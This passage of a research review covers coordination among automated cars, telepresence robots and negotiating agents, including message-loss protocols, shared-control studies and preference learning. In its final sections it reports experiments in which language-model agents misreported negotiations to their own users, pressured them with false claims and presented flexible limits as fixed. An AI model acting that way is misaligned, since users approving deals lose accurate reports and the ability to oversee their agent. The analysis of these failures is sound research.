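More confirmations would not remove the doubt. If B had to acknowledge the Confirmation, B would not know whether the acknowledgement had arrived, and so on. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Suppose a protocol with a fixed maximum number of messages guaranteed that both cars would act or neither would, whichever messages were lost. The sender of the last message in a successful exchange can't tell whether it arrived, so the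 sender acts either way. To match, the receiver must also act either way, so the message was unnecessary. Without it, the same argument applies to the message before, and so on until no messages are left. The cars would then have to act together without having communicated.

So engineers can't guarantee that both sides always know they have a deal, but they can design the system so that a misunderstanding wastes time instead of causing a crash. In the lane change, A measures the gap before it moves, because B's promise is only a reason to expect one. *When Cooperation Should End* (2026) describes a further check, in which A stops the manoeuvre if it receives a message from B that belongs to neither the negotiation nor the manoeuvre, such as an ordinary Intent message. The paper also adds a message for cancelling a coordination already under way.

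The intersection protocol keeps a car out until it has permission to enter. If L's request is lost, L has no permission and waits. If P's GRANT is lost, both cars wait, which causes a delay but is safe. If L's RELEASE is lost, P infers from L's position that L has left. No single lost message leaves both cars with permission to enter. Dresner and Stone set themselves the same standard, accepting that a lost message might make someone ten seconds late but not that it might cause a collision.

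Repeating messages makes failures rarer. *AutoMCM* (2021) tested lane changes at 30 km/h with artificial message loss, resending each message every tenth of a second, and found that waiting up to one second for an answer worked best. That allows about ten attempts. If each fails independently 20% of the time, all ten fail about once in ten million negotiations. The half-second limit in the motorway simulations allows only about five attempts, which all fail about once in 3,000 negotiations. But losses are often not independent, since a lorry between two cars can block every attempt. Waiting longer also has a drawback, because a car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres each second.

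*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) lists a busy partner and a bad radio link among the reasons that negotiations fail. A requesting car that gets no reply cannot always tell which is the cause, but it should keep to its own lane in either case.

### What can be proved

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) proves that cars following a set of driving rules never collide (safety) and that every car eventually reaches its destination (liveness). Liveness matters because a rule telling every car to stop forever would be safe.

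The safety proof depends on a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops. All cars start in positions where this plan is safe. At every step, each car may take only actions that avoid a collision and leave every car with a safe backup plan. Because each step preserves this condition, it holds for as long as the cars drive. A car therefore only has to check that its next move leaves every car able to stop safely, and doesn't have to predict what the others will do far into the future.

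For liveness, the cars need a fair way to settle conflicts over lane changes. Each car counts how many steps it has gone without making progress. The car with the highest count wins, and its count returns to zero once it moves forward. Identifying numbers are used only to break ties, so no car gains a lasting advantage from its number.

Even so, traffic can lock up if cars fill every space around a city block and each waits for the one ahead. Cai and colleagues therefore proved liveness only for sparse traffic, with fewer than *M* − 1 cars on the whole network, where *M* is the number of spaces in the smallest loop, not counting intersections. If that loop has 20 spaces, the guarantee covers at most 18 cars in the entire city. This is a worst-case limit, and 100 simulated runs on each of three maps produced no collisions or deadlocks, even with more cars than the limit allows. On a straight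 road, 77% of cars had reached their destinations by the end of the runs, compared with 36% in small city blocks and 43% in large ones.

Both proofs assume that every car follows the rules, communicates without errors, and has complete information about the other cars near it. They also assume that roads have at most two lanes in each direction, that every intersection has traffic lights, and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. Casimiro and colleagues allow for imperfect communication but still assume that everybody follows the protocol. Neither proof covers an ordinary street, but their assumptions show what would have to change for a proof to do so.

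A driver in a hurry might break that shared assumption by modifying a car to report a false position or request gaps it does not need, and cooperative cars would brake for it. A digital signature can show which device sent a message but not whether the message is true. Casimiro and colleagues acknowledge that malicious drivers could exploit a system built on declared intentions. Their cars therefore run a separate risk estimator in the background, which triggers emergency braking when the estimated risk exceeds 75%.

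### Negotiating in ordinary language

Every protocol described so far has a fixed list of messages, so the cars can negotiate only about situations that the designers expected. Some researchers have replaced the list with language models, which let cars discuss a conflict in sentences. One car might offer to slow down if another goes ahead, and a third might ask both to wait.

In *CoLMDriver*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), cars that are likely to conflict form a group and take turns sending messages. An evaluator running on one of the cars turns the conversation into a driving plan for each car, then scores the plans on safety, efficiency and whether all the cars seem to agree to them. It sends criticism back to the group for another round until the plans are good enough. Meanwhile, a separate, faster program keeps driving each car.

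To test it, Liu and colleagues built ten kinds of conflict in the driving simulator CARLA, with two to eight cars on largely overlapping routes. They varied these to make 92 tasks, and counted a task as a success if the cars completed their routes without any penalty. *CoLMIN*, by Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), changes the method so that each car suggests several plans per round, because cars that suggest only one tend to stick to it. The table gives the success rates without pedestrians, cyclists or other traffic in the way. TCP is a system in which each car drives alone, and CoDriving is an earlier cooperative system.

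| System | All tasks | Intersections | Merges | Lane changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP | 50% | 50% | 70% | 0% |
| CoDriving | 57% | 61% | 75% | 0% |
| Fixed rules based on traffic norms | 72% | 72% | 90% | 25% |
| CoLMDriver | 80% | 72% | 92% | 50% |
| CoLMIN | 81% | 78% | 90% | 63% |

The comparison with fixed rules is the most informative. Liu and colleagues report an 11% higher success rate than existing approaches, which matches the relative improvement from 72% to 80%. But the fixed rules did just as well as CoLMDriver at intersections and almost as well at merges. Nearly all the benefit of negotiation came in lane changes, and there may have been as few as eight lane-change tasks, since all the success rates for them are multiples of one eighth. If there were eight, the difference between 25% and 50% is two tasks. Huang and colleagues did not include fixed rules in their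 comparison, although they are the cheapest alternative.

The tests do show what negotiation can fix. Without it, the underlying driving program succeeded in only 13% of tasks. Cars using another language-model system, LMDrive, sometimes stopped close together and each yielded to the other, the same stand-off as in the merge game. But when Liu and colleagues let cars negotiate without first sorting them into groups, the cars kept stopping and the success rate fell to zero, worse than with no negotiation.

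Slow negotiation is a more serious problem. Negotiations in CoLMIN took an average of 9.5 seconds on a computer with four high-end graphics processors, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 130 metres in that time. The baseline method took 8.1 seconds, but only 34% of its negotiations reached agreement, compared with 86% for CoLMIN. Including computing delays in the merging tests lowered the overall driving score by only about 3% for CoLMIN and 7% for CoLMDriver, presumably because the faster program kept the cars safe during negotiations. That would be harder at motorway speed, where drivers have only a few seconds to merge.

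Both systems aim to maximise the total driving performance of all the cars. This is the benevolent agent assumption, which Rosenschein and Genesereth dropped in 1985. A language model told to get one passenger home first might exaggerate the passenger's hurry or refuse to give way, but these experiments don't test that.

All these results come from simulation. Huang and colleagues note that real roads would add sensor errors, radio delays and more varied human behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that coordination by large AI models of this kind lacks safety guarantees that anyone can verify in real time in open traffic. A fixed protocol is easier to verify because people can at least list its possible states and check them.

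### Traffic in which some people have no agent

For the foreseeable future, most cars will share the road with people who have no negotiating agent, a situation called *mixed traffic*. The protocols above fail at the first step in mixed traffic because a cyclist, for example, cannot reply to a GET message. If the protocol requires the cyclist's permission, the car has to wait until the cyclist has gone, but if it leaves the cyclist out, the permissions the car collects are no longer enough to make the turn safe.

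Even in simulation, other road users make cooperation harder. When Huang and colleagues added pedestrians and cyclists to the tests, CoLMIN's success rate fell from 81% to 67% and CoLMDriver's from 80% to 63%. CoLMIN's success rate fell more at intersections, from 78% to 53%.

One response is to keep human drivers under signals they already understand. Dresner and Stone's manager can imitate a traffic light, and they extended it to handle human-driven cars alongside automated ones. Another response is to let people drive as they like and adjust the automated cars around them. *CoSafe* does this with a roadside computer that sends new paths only to the automated cars it has flagged.

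Without such equipment, the car has to infer what people intend. In the merge game, suppose car B has a human driver and no agent, and let *q* be the probability that the driver yields. If car A goes, its passenger gets 3*q* − 100(1 − *q*) on average. If A yields, the passenger gets 1 − *q*. Going is better only if *q* is greater than 101/104, so A should go only if it is more than 97% sure that the driver will yield.

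A car that knew only that four out of five drivers yield should therefore wait, but A can also watch how B moves. Suppose that 90% of drivers who are going to yield slow down early, and only 5% of the others do. If B slows down early, the probability that its driver will yield rises from 80% to almost 99% (0.72 divided by 0.73), and A can go. A message granting permission would give A the same assurance sooner.

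Those percentages are hard to find out. *Behavioural models for transparent negotiations between AVs and human road users* (Markkula, He and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to model how people behave. Mechanistic models start from theories of perception or decision-making. They help to explain behaviour but do not work well for complicated real streets. Data-driven models learn from large numbers of recorded encounters and can work for such streets, but it is hard to see how they reach their predictions, and they may miss details that matter to the people involved.

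Their project found, for example, that models of pedestrians and vehicles work better with behavioural game theory, which allows for the ways people depart from perfect calculation, than with conventional game theory. It also found that a cyclist's head movements, gaze and pedalling help to predict what happens when the cyclist meets a vehicle. An automated car has to learn such cues from data.

Automated cars are so new that data on encounters with them are scarce, so much of the project's research studied people interacting with other people. This research assumes that encounters with automated cars will work in much the same way, which may be wrong. For example, a pedestrian who has learned that robotaxis always stop might step out in front of one but wait for a human driver, and recordings of human drivers would not show this difference.

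## Robots steered by remote operators who cannot see or hear each other

Even without a negotiating agent, a driver or cyclist can look around, but the operator of a telepresence robot sees the corridor only through a camera and can tell little about another robot's operator by looking at the robot. In the museum example, the visitors in Lyon and Osaka are the principals, and the software on each visitor's robot could act as their agent. How much the software can settle for them depends on how much of the steering they leave to it.

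### What the operator lacks

According to *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (Mbanisi and Gennert, 2022), telepresence operators have trouble driving among people because they have a narrow field of view and a poor sense of what is around the robot. Their view and their commands are also delayed. Suppose the picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the operator takes half a second to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to travel back. Two robots approaching each other, each at a leisurely walking pace of 0.85 metres per second, would get 1.7 metres closer in that second. If they were three metres apart when the picture left the camera, they would cover more than half the gap before either robot responded.

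A bad connection adds to the operators' difficulties. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, 20 people steered simulated robots while the researchers varied the time between the images they saw. Gaps of up to half a second caused negligible discomfort, but people could not ignore gaps of two seconds or more.

The operator also cannot communicate with the person steering the other robot. In the same study, seven pairs of people shared nine simulated robots and had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal. When partners could not communicate at all, they reported a heavier workload, less trust in the system and a poorer grasp of the situation than under any other condition. But scores did not differ significantly between conditions, perhaps because the pairs improved with practice and most finished early.

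A newer experiment did find a difference in performance. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026), eight pairs carried out a rescue mission in a simulated nuclear power station, with one person flying a drone and the other driving a ground robot. Pairs who sat together and shared a display had 0.9 collisions per trial. This rose to 3.0 when they shared the display but sat apart, and to 3.3 when they sat together but each saw only their own robot's camera feed. Pairs could talk in all three conditions. They used more words in the two harder ones (250 and 299 per trial, compared with 158) but still had more collisions.

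A faster network would shorten the delay, but it would not shorten the operator's reaction time or show what is outside the camera's view. The robot therefore has to handle some of the control itself, since it can measure distances and brake without waiting for an operator.

### Mixing two commands

*Shared control* is any arrangement in which the operator's commands and the robot's own software together determine how the robot moves. One method, called blending, takes a weighted average of the two:

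*u* = *a*·*u*_human + (1 − *a*)·*u*_robot

Here *u* is the velocity the robot actually adopts, *u*_human is what the operator asks for, *u*_robot is what the software would do, and *a* is the operator's share, between 0 and 1. (Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, use the same rule but give the letter to the robot's share.)

Suppose the operator commands 0.8 metres per second forward, while the software detects a person one metre ahead and commands a stop. If the operator's weight, *a*, is 0.5, the robot moves at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 metres per second and reaches the person in 2.5 seconds. If *a* is 0.25, it moves at 0.2 metres per second and reaches the person in 5 seconds. Blending gives the person more time to step aside, but it doesn't stop the robot. To cancel the operator's command at *a* = 0.5, the software would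 have to command 0.8 metres per second in reverse.

Averaging can turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If the operator steers left around a pillar while the software steers equally hard to the right, an equal blend drives the robot straight into the pillar. A blending system therefore also needs to check the blended command. In *HI-DWA*, Kalliokoski, Sakcak and colleagues (2022) cite four earlier systems that blend paths and find that only two check properly for collisions.

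Collier and colleagues tested blending with 24 people, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects on a table. They blended only the direction of movement and let the joystick alone set the speed. This works well for grasping a can, because the arm stops when the operator releases the joystick, but a telepresence robot built this way could not brake on its own for someone in the corridor. As the robot's share of control rose, performance improved, but people's *sense of agency* (the feeling that their own actions cause what happens) declined.

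### Safeguards and switching

A safeguard passes on the operator's commands unchanged until they are about to cause a collision, and then blocks them. With switching, either the operator or the software drives, and the operator decides when to change over. Both methods set *a* in the formula to either 1 or 0, never to a value in between. The table shows what each method does when the software commands a stop while the operator is still commanding forward motion at 0.8 metres per second.

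| Method | Robot's speed | Can the operator still hit the person? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blending, *a* = 0.5 | 0.4 m/s | Yes |
| Safeguard | 0 | No, if the sensors and brakes work |
| Switching, operator driving | 0.8 m/s | Yes |
| Switching, software driving | 0 | No, if the sensors and brakes work |

Batmaz, Maiero and colleagues (2020), in *How automatic speed control based on distance affects user behaviours*, tested a mild safeguard on a real robot, the commercial Beam+. Their software slowed it from 0.85 to as little as 0.17 metres per second near obstacles, but never stopped it. Twelve people drove through a narrow obstacle course four times each, twice with the slowdown and twice without. The slowdown cut collisions per run from about 25 to about 15, counting light touches. (The paper reports this as averages of 6.36 and 3.69 for each of four categories of collision.) Frontal collisions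 hard enough to move an object fell from 5.6 to 1.0. The runs did not take significantly longer, and all twelve people preferred the slowdown.

Opinions of the slowdown changed when the researchers added people. Twelve new participants drove the robot through a mock conference, where they had to collect a badge, ask for directions and get past actors who stood in a queue and at first would not move aside. There were only ten collisions, too few to show whether the slowdown reduced them. Seven of the twelve participants preferred to drive without the slowdown. One complained that it "was going against my intention of wanting to get a closer look". People at a conference use the robot to approach others, and a distance sensor can't distinguish someone the operator wants to talk to from someone the robot is about to hit.

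Kalliokoski and colleagues compared switching with a form of shared control that avoids the problem with averages. Many times a second, their software considers a range of combinations of speed and turn, discards those that would cause a collision, and picks the one that best fits both the planned route and the operator's command. The operator can influence the choice but cannot steer the robot into anything its sensors detect.

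In the experiment, 32 people wearing virtual reality headsets rode a simulated robot to a meeting they were late for. The route had potholes and scaffolding that the robot's sensors could not detect, which gave them a reason to intervene. They arrived after an average of 172 seconds with shared control and 187 with switching, and had no collisions with shared control but three with switching. Twenty-two found shared control easier, but only half preferred it. Ten of the sixteen who chose switching gave having more control as a reason, and one of them explained that "it was always clear who was in control".

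The design of the test may partly explain this. Under switching, the robot stopped when the operator took over and did nothing, whereas under shared control it always kept driving towards the meeting. Some people had also felt they were fighting the robot, because it returned to its own route soon after they stopped steering.

*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, therefore gave the operator's input a longer-lasting effect. The planner assigns a penalty to every spot on the map and looks for the route with the lowest total. When the operator points to one side, the software lowers the penalty for a strip on that side, but obstacles keep the highest penalty, so the route still goes around them. Two experiments with 20 people each again compared shared control with switching, on a simulated forest path with pools of toxic waste. The first included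 a one-second control delay, and in the second people also had to spot animals along the way. Shared control was no less efficient, but it did not significantly reduce the workload. With samples this small, the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Why operators want the last word

Operators may want final authority partly for practical reasons. An operator may know about a pothole the sensors miss, or have just asked someone in a queue to let the robot through. Mbanisi and Gennert also point out that fully autonomous navigation is not yet reliable in unusual situations, and that some operators don't trust it.

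Operators care about control for its own sake. Mbanisi and Gennert had 15 people steer a simulated robot through a hall full of walking pedestrians, with several kinds of help. On a seven-point scale, people rated their sense of control at 6.5 without any help, 6.3 when the screen showed a suggested path, and 4.8 when the joystick pushed their hand in the suggested direction. Eleven of the 15 ranked the push on its own last. None of the aids had a clear effect on how often the robot came too close to someone, perhaps because the participants were already confident they could manage alone.

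Who takes control away from an operator may also matter. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey of 21 people about household robots, respondents' sense of agency suffered more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted autonomously. If the same is true for robots in corridors, operators might accept an automatic swerve more readily than a takeover by the company's remote staff, but a small survey about household tasks can't establish that.

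An interface that only makes suggestions leaves the operator with full authority, but the robot then cannot make a binding agreement with an oncoming robot, because the operator can always overrule it.

### Passing in a corridor without a message

The two museum robots could avoid each other without a radio link if both followed the same rule. One suitable rule is reciprocal velocity obstacles, which Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha published in 2008 and Mbanisi and Gennert adapted for their own system. Each robot measures the other's position and velocity and works out which of its own velocities would lead to a collision.

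If each robot takes the simplest approach and avoids the collision completely by itself, both swerve, and together they move twice as far as they need to. Each then calculates that its original course is clear again and turns back, which puts them on a collision course once more, as in the hallway dance of the service robots described earlier.

Under the reciprocal rule, each robot makes only part of the change:

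*v*_new = (1 − *α*)·*v*_now + *α*·*v*_full

Here *v*_now is the robot's current velocity, *v*_full is the velocity that would avoid the collision if the other robot did nothing, and *α* is the fraction of the change from *v*_now to *v*_full that the robot makes. If both robots use *α* = 0.5, each makes half the change it would need to avoid the collision alone.

Suppose two robots, each 0.6 metres wide, are heading straight for each other at 0.8 metres per second, with 3.2 metres between their centres. Their centres would meet in two seconds. To pass safely, their centres should be 0.8 metres apart sideways by then, so the sideways gap has to grow at 0.4 metres per second. If each robot moves to its own side at 0.2 metres per second, each will have shifted 0.4 metres after two seconds.

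Suppose the operator of robot B overrides the rule and drives straight ahead. Robot A still contributes its 0.2 metres per second, but robot B does not contribute the other 0.2. If nothing else changed, the centres would be only 0.4 metres apart when the robots met, and robots 0.6 metres wide would collide.

But A can recalculate as it moves. If it does so every tenth of a second, it finds each time that B has not moved aside, and makes half of the change still needed. Its sideways speed rises from 0.2 metres per second to about 0.3, then 0.36, then 0.39. Within half a second, A is doing almost all the avoiding, at a little over 0.4 metres per second. This prevents the collision as long as A has room to move and its own operator doesn't interfere. It also benefits B's operator, who keeps a straight course while A makes the whole detour, much as the aggressive car manufacturer's customers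 gained at the merge.

The rule sets in advance how much of the work of avoiding a collision each robot does. These shares determine how the robots move, not who is legally at fault. Because the shares are set before the robots meet, this is coordination without negotiation in our terms, and it needs even less communication than the aircraft system. But the designers have to agree on the shares beforehand. If one company sets its robots to do 30% of the avoiding and the other 50%, their first response falls a fifth short of what is needed, and the robots have to make up the rest later.

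The robots also need to choose compatible sides. If they are slightly out of line, each can move further towards the side it is already on, and their choices will match. If they are exactly in line, or the sensors can't tell, they need another shared rule, such as keeping to the right. An operator who steers left to look at a painting could also disrupt this choice.

The reciprocal rule works badly with blending. Suppose both operators push straight ahead, and each robot's software computes a sideways velocity of 0.2 metres per second. With *a* = 0.5, each robot moves sideways at only 0.1, so their combined sideways speed is half of the 0.4 they need, even though neither operator meant to override the software. It would be better to apply the operator's preference earlier, when the software chooses among the safe velocities, as Kalliokoski and colleagues did in 2022. Each robot could then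 make its full share of the change and still follow its operator's wishes as far as the safe velocities allow.

### What experiments with separate operators have tested

None of the experiments above tested this corridor situation. The studies of shared control put one person at a time in charge of a robot, and the pairs in the other studies had a common goal and did the coordinating themselves. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (Graves, Kong and colleagues, 2026), 16 pairs of people, each steering one humanoid robot, lifted a plastic crate together and turned it over. They too shared a goal and coordinated with each other, by watching the video and talking. Gloves that vibrated when a robot's fingers touched the crate were popular but had no detectable effect on how long the task took.

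There seem to be few direct tests of telepresence robots settling conflicts between separate operators. The case for letting them do so therefore rests on the corridor arithmetic and on what a single operator will tolerate. A direct test would give two strangers a robot each, cut the voice link, and record how often the robots collide and how often the operators override the rule.

Preferences from telepresence may not carry over to delivery robots or cars with remote assistance. The remote supervisor in the Serve collision was doing a job, and may have had different reasons to intervene than a museum visitor who wants to explore.

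### When two people command the same robot

Two remote visitors might also share a robot and disagree about where it should go. The interface in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* executed the most recent command. This rule is simple, but two people who keep correcting each other could send the robot back and forth indefinitely. Averaging their commands would bring back the problem with the pillar.

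*A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) describes an interface that prevents conflicting commands by giving one operator at a time a "control lease" on each robot. Eighteen pairs of people tested the interface with three robots. The pairs coordinated better when both partners worked around the same virtual map in the same room, but this is weak evidence about the leases, since the control tools were the same in either case.

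Another option is to follow whichever person is more confident. Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* with participants who worked alone. In each of 100 trials, a participant drove two simulated robots through a narrow gap, for six seconds each, then judged which one responded with less delay and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers recruited 100 people, kept the data from 80, and afterwards used a computer to match those 80 into all 3,160 possible pairs. When the two members of a pair had disagreed, the computer took the more confident answer.

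These answers were more accurate on average than those of the better member of each pair. But the method did worse than the better member when the two differed in accuracy by more than eight percentage points, or when both were poor judges of their own confidence. The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the results are, because they treat the pairs as independent even though every person appears in 79 of them. Two people who met might also defer to each other or argue, which matching their answers by computer can't show.

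The experiment supports combining judgements when both people want the same thing and one answer is right. In the corridor, however, both operators may be certain that they want to go first. If the more confident one always went first, each would have a reason to claim full confidence.

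## How an agent learns and represents what its principal wants

A telepresence robot learns what its operator wants many times a second, through a joystick, but an agent that rents a flat or negotiates a merge has to rely on what it learned earlier, perhaps from a short conversation or from watching how the person behaved. It may misjudge its principal, and it may also represent the principal so single-mindedly that it treats the other side badly.

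### Instructions, preferences and interests

A *mandate* is what the principal has authorised the agent to seek, concede and disclose. Suppose Nadia uses a software agent to find a flat. She authorises it to seek a rent of at most €900 a month and to concede on the length of the lease. It may disclose her income, but not the date she has to leave her current flat, because a landlord who knew the date could wait until she was desperate.

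Three landlords make final offers, all within the mandate.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Terms | Why the agent might choose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | €880 | Two-year lease, edge of town | Nadia said "as cheap as possible" |
| B | €895 | One-year lease, next to a station | Her last four flats were all next to stations |
| C | €900 | One month's notice | She has applied for a job abroad |

Flat A follows her *stated instructions* to the agent. Flat B follows her *inferred preferences*, which the agent worked out from her past choices. Flat C serves her *real interests*, meaning what would be best for her given all the facts, including those she forgot to mention. If she gets the job and leaves after six months, flat A could cost her another 18 months' rent (€15,840) unless someone takes over the lease. Flat C would cost her only €120 more than flat A over those six months, plus up to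 one month's rent for the notice period.

The agent can't serve an interest it doesn't know about. Even if it found the job application in Nadia's email, it would be presumptuous to sign for flat C without telling her, since she may have decided not to go. It seems better for the agent to ask when it suspects an interest, and to use inferred preferences only where the instructions leave a choice open. An advantage of instructions is that Nadia can check afterwards whether the agent followed them.

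An agent can judge its principal's taste accurately and still buy something the principal has no use for. In *Project Deal* (2026), a trial marketplace run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, an agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned.

### A proposal for traffic

Jansen's personal mobility agent would have to learn what its principal wants in traffic, where there is no time to ask. It would keep a model of one person's preferences, such as which gaps they consider safe, how hard they like to accelerate, how willing they are to yield and how much delay they will tolerate. The agent could build the initial model from simple questions, demographic details, personality tests and perhaps a short calibration drive. It would then adjust the model by observing which manoeuvres the person accepts or overrides and occasionally asking for quick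 feedback. The person could also change the policy directly, for example by telling the agent to be more assertive in light traffic.

At a merge, the agents would use these models to negotiate under shared safety rules. Suppose the rules require at least 1.5 seconds between cars. Ana likes a gap of 2.5 seconds and doesn't mind a delay of up to six seconds. Ben would accept a one-second gap, which the rules forbid, and wants a delay of no more than two seconds. If yielding delays a car by about three seconds, the agents can meet both people's limits only by letting Ben go first. Ana's agent might then report that it yielded early to keep her preferred gap.

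Ana may be content with that. But if she meets someone like Ben at a hundred merges, she loses five minutes by being patient, so she has a reason to tell her agent that she is in more of a hurry than she is. Jansen expects some users to try to outsmart the system, and suggests separating how an agent communicates, which can adapt to the user, from what it is allowed to do. Fixed safety rules would stop Ben from getting his one-second gap, but they wouldn't stop him or Ana from exaggerating their impatience, because refusing to yield can be safe if the other car gives way.

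Jansen leaves open how much the agent should report. It could work in the background and mention only important deviations, or periodically summarise the compromises it has made. The first option requires less attention from people, but they might not notice that their agent yields far more often than they would like. Jansen also proposes that the agent explain what caused an outcome, such as a safety rule or a compromise with another agent.

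Jansen's position paper proposes all this but reports no prototype or user study. Some of the parts exist separately. Jansen cites driver-assistance systems that learn how a person likes to drive, and experiments that adapted vehicle displays to individuals through short interactive sessions. Other researchers have studied passengers negotiating with their own car through a language model. But existing work on negotiation between vehicles does not give each car a lasting model of the person it represents.

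Learning from overrides is one weak point. A passenger who takes over at a merge may dislike the size of the gap, but may also be late for a train or have seen a child near the road. If the passenger does nothing, they may approve of the driving or be asleep. An agent that treats every override as a lasting preference would soon misjudge what its principal wants. An experiment with books, rather than traffic, helps show how well an agent can learn a person's preferences from a short introduction.

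### What an agent learns in five minutes

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then pitched each person's book to other people's agents on a trading floor and haggled over exchanges. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

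The participants also ranked ten books by how much they appealed to them, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent typically put about 27 in the right order, while a random ranking would get about 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But if somebody offers to exchange one of these books for another, the agent will still misjudge which one its principal prefers about two times in five.

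How much this matters depends on which pairs the agent gets wrong, which the 61% figure doesn't show. Suppose a reader values four books at 10, 9, 2 and 1. One agent ranks them in the order 9, 10, 1, 2, and another in the order 2, 10, 9, 1. Each has four of the six pairs in the right order, but the first agent would choose a book worth 9 to the reader and the second a book worth 2.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Better bargaining would not have solved this problem, because an agent that ranks the books wrongly may bargain well and still return with one its principal doesn't want.

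The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Agents told to be tough and unsentimental had a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report on agents that negotiate for people. But telling an agent to bargain harder probably can't make up for a weaker model.

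A major strength of the experiment is that it used real people's tastes, while most tests of negotiating agents use invented preferences. But everyone in it worked for the company that built the agents, and the most anyone could lose was a book they were already giving away. If the agent were negotiating their salary, people might say more in the chat or be more guarded.

### When the agent should ask

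If agents mostly lack information, the obvious remedy is to let them ask for more. Suppose an agent is choosing between two books and believes, with probability *p*, that its principal would prefer the first. Choosing wrongly would cost the principal *L*, and a question would cost *c* in time and annoyance. If the principal always knows the answer, the agent should ask whenever

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

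With *p* at 0.61, a loss of £5 and a cost of 50p, the expected loss from not asking is £1.95, so the question is worth asking until the agent is more than 90% sure. At a merge, the gap will have closed before the passenger answers, so a mobility agent has to get its answers in advance.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found that asking affects more than what the agent knows, contrary to the formula's assumption. They had pairs of agents play seven bargaining games, such as agreeing on the price of a used car, splitting $100 or dividing camping supplies. In one version, neither agent had a user to talk to, and each received a written description of its user's preferences. In the other, one agent could consult its user over a private channel. This user could not see the messages between the agents but had to approve the final deal. Each of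 eight models played each game 100 times in each version, for a total of 11,200 runs.

With a user present, the agent's side got 13.7% more on average. The agents made more offers (5.0 per negotiation instead of 2.9) and usually conceded in smaller steps. The gain seems to have come from users pushing their agents to hold out for more and being able to refuse a deal they thought too low. Better knowledge of the user's preferences is a less likely explanation, because the agents without a user had those preferences in writing.

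The gain from having a user was about 36% in a simple negotiation over price and 26% in splitting the $100, where one side's gain is usually the other side's loss. The user made no significant difference in the two games where players divide several kinds of item and can both gain by trading what they value least. So a user seems to help an agent take a larger share, but not to find a better deal for both sides. Two users splitting a fixed amount couldn't both get this advantage.

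The agents also behaved worse. Pan and colleagues used another language model to check the transcripts for misconduct such as false reports, made-up deadlines and offers of things that were not up for negotiation. They also tested the agents with users who took little part in the negotiation.

| What the user does | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct towards the other side | Runs with misconduct towards the agent's own user |
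| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No user | – | 2.6% | Not possible |
| Only ever replies "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | About 4% | 8.6% |
| Takes part at the start, then leaves it to the agent | +7.0% | About 4% | 8.8% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

If the user says nothing useful, the gain in payout disappears, but more than half of the misconduct towards the user remains. Pan and colleagues found essentially no correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payout. Negotiations with a user were longer, which gave agents more chances to misbehave, but length explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side.

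"Misconduct" is a broad label here. Much of the misconduct towards the other side was confusion. For example, one agent said an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen by $200. A transcript can't show whether an agent was lying or had lost track. Rates also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, misled or pressured its own user in 50% of runs, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Without Haiku 4.5, the average falls from 14.3% to about 9%, so choosing a good model may prevent much of the problem.

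The users were also simulated by a language model, with exact preferences written out in advance. A real Nadia might be vaguer, less attentive or quicker to notice that something was wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real users may interact with agents differently, and that their experiments do not fully explain why the agents' behaviour changes.

In about 13% of runs, however, the agent misreported the negotiation to its user or left out an important alternative, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a person to approve deals. In one run, an agent pressed its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Users who see only such a summary can't tell that they are approving a deal on false grounds. A simple safeguard would be to show them the other side's latest offer, copied from the message record, next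 to the agent's account of it.

Agents also misstated what their users wanted. In 17.4% of runs with a user, compared with 2.9% without one, the agent presented a flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and told the agent not to make up a stricter one, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". The agent had understood the preference well enough, but exceeded its mandate by misrepresenting it. The tactic also hardly benefited the user, as it was only weakly related to payouts.

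### What an agent owes the other side

An agent may declare a false limit to help its principal. Human representatives have long had to decide how far such help may go, and Anthropic has reportedly been asking law firms about it. According to an October 2026 Financial Times report, relayed by 凤凰网科技, the company wants to know how lawyers protect a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without overriding the other side. The Financial Times report relies on two unnamed people who know the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, so it is evidence of what the company is considering, not what it has decided.

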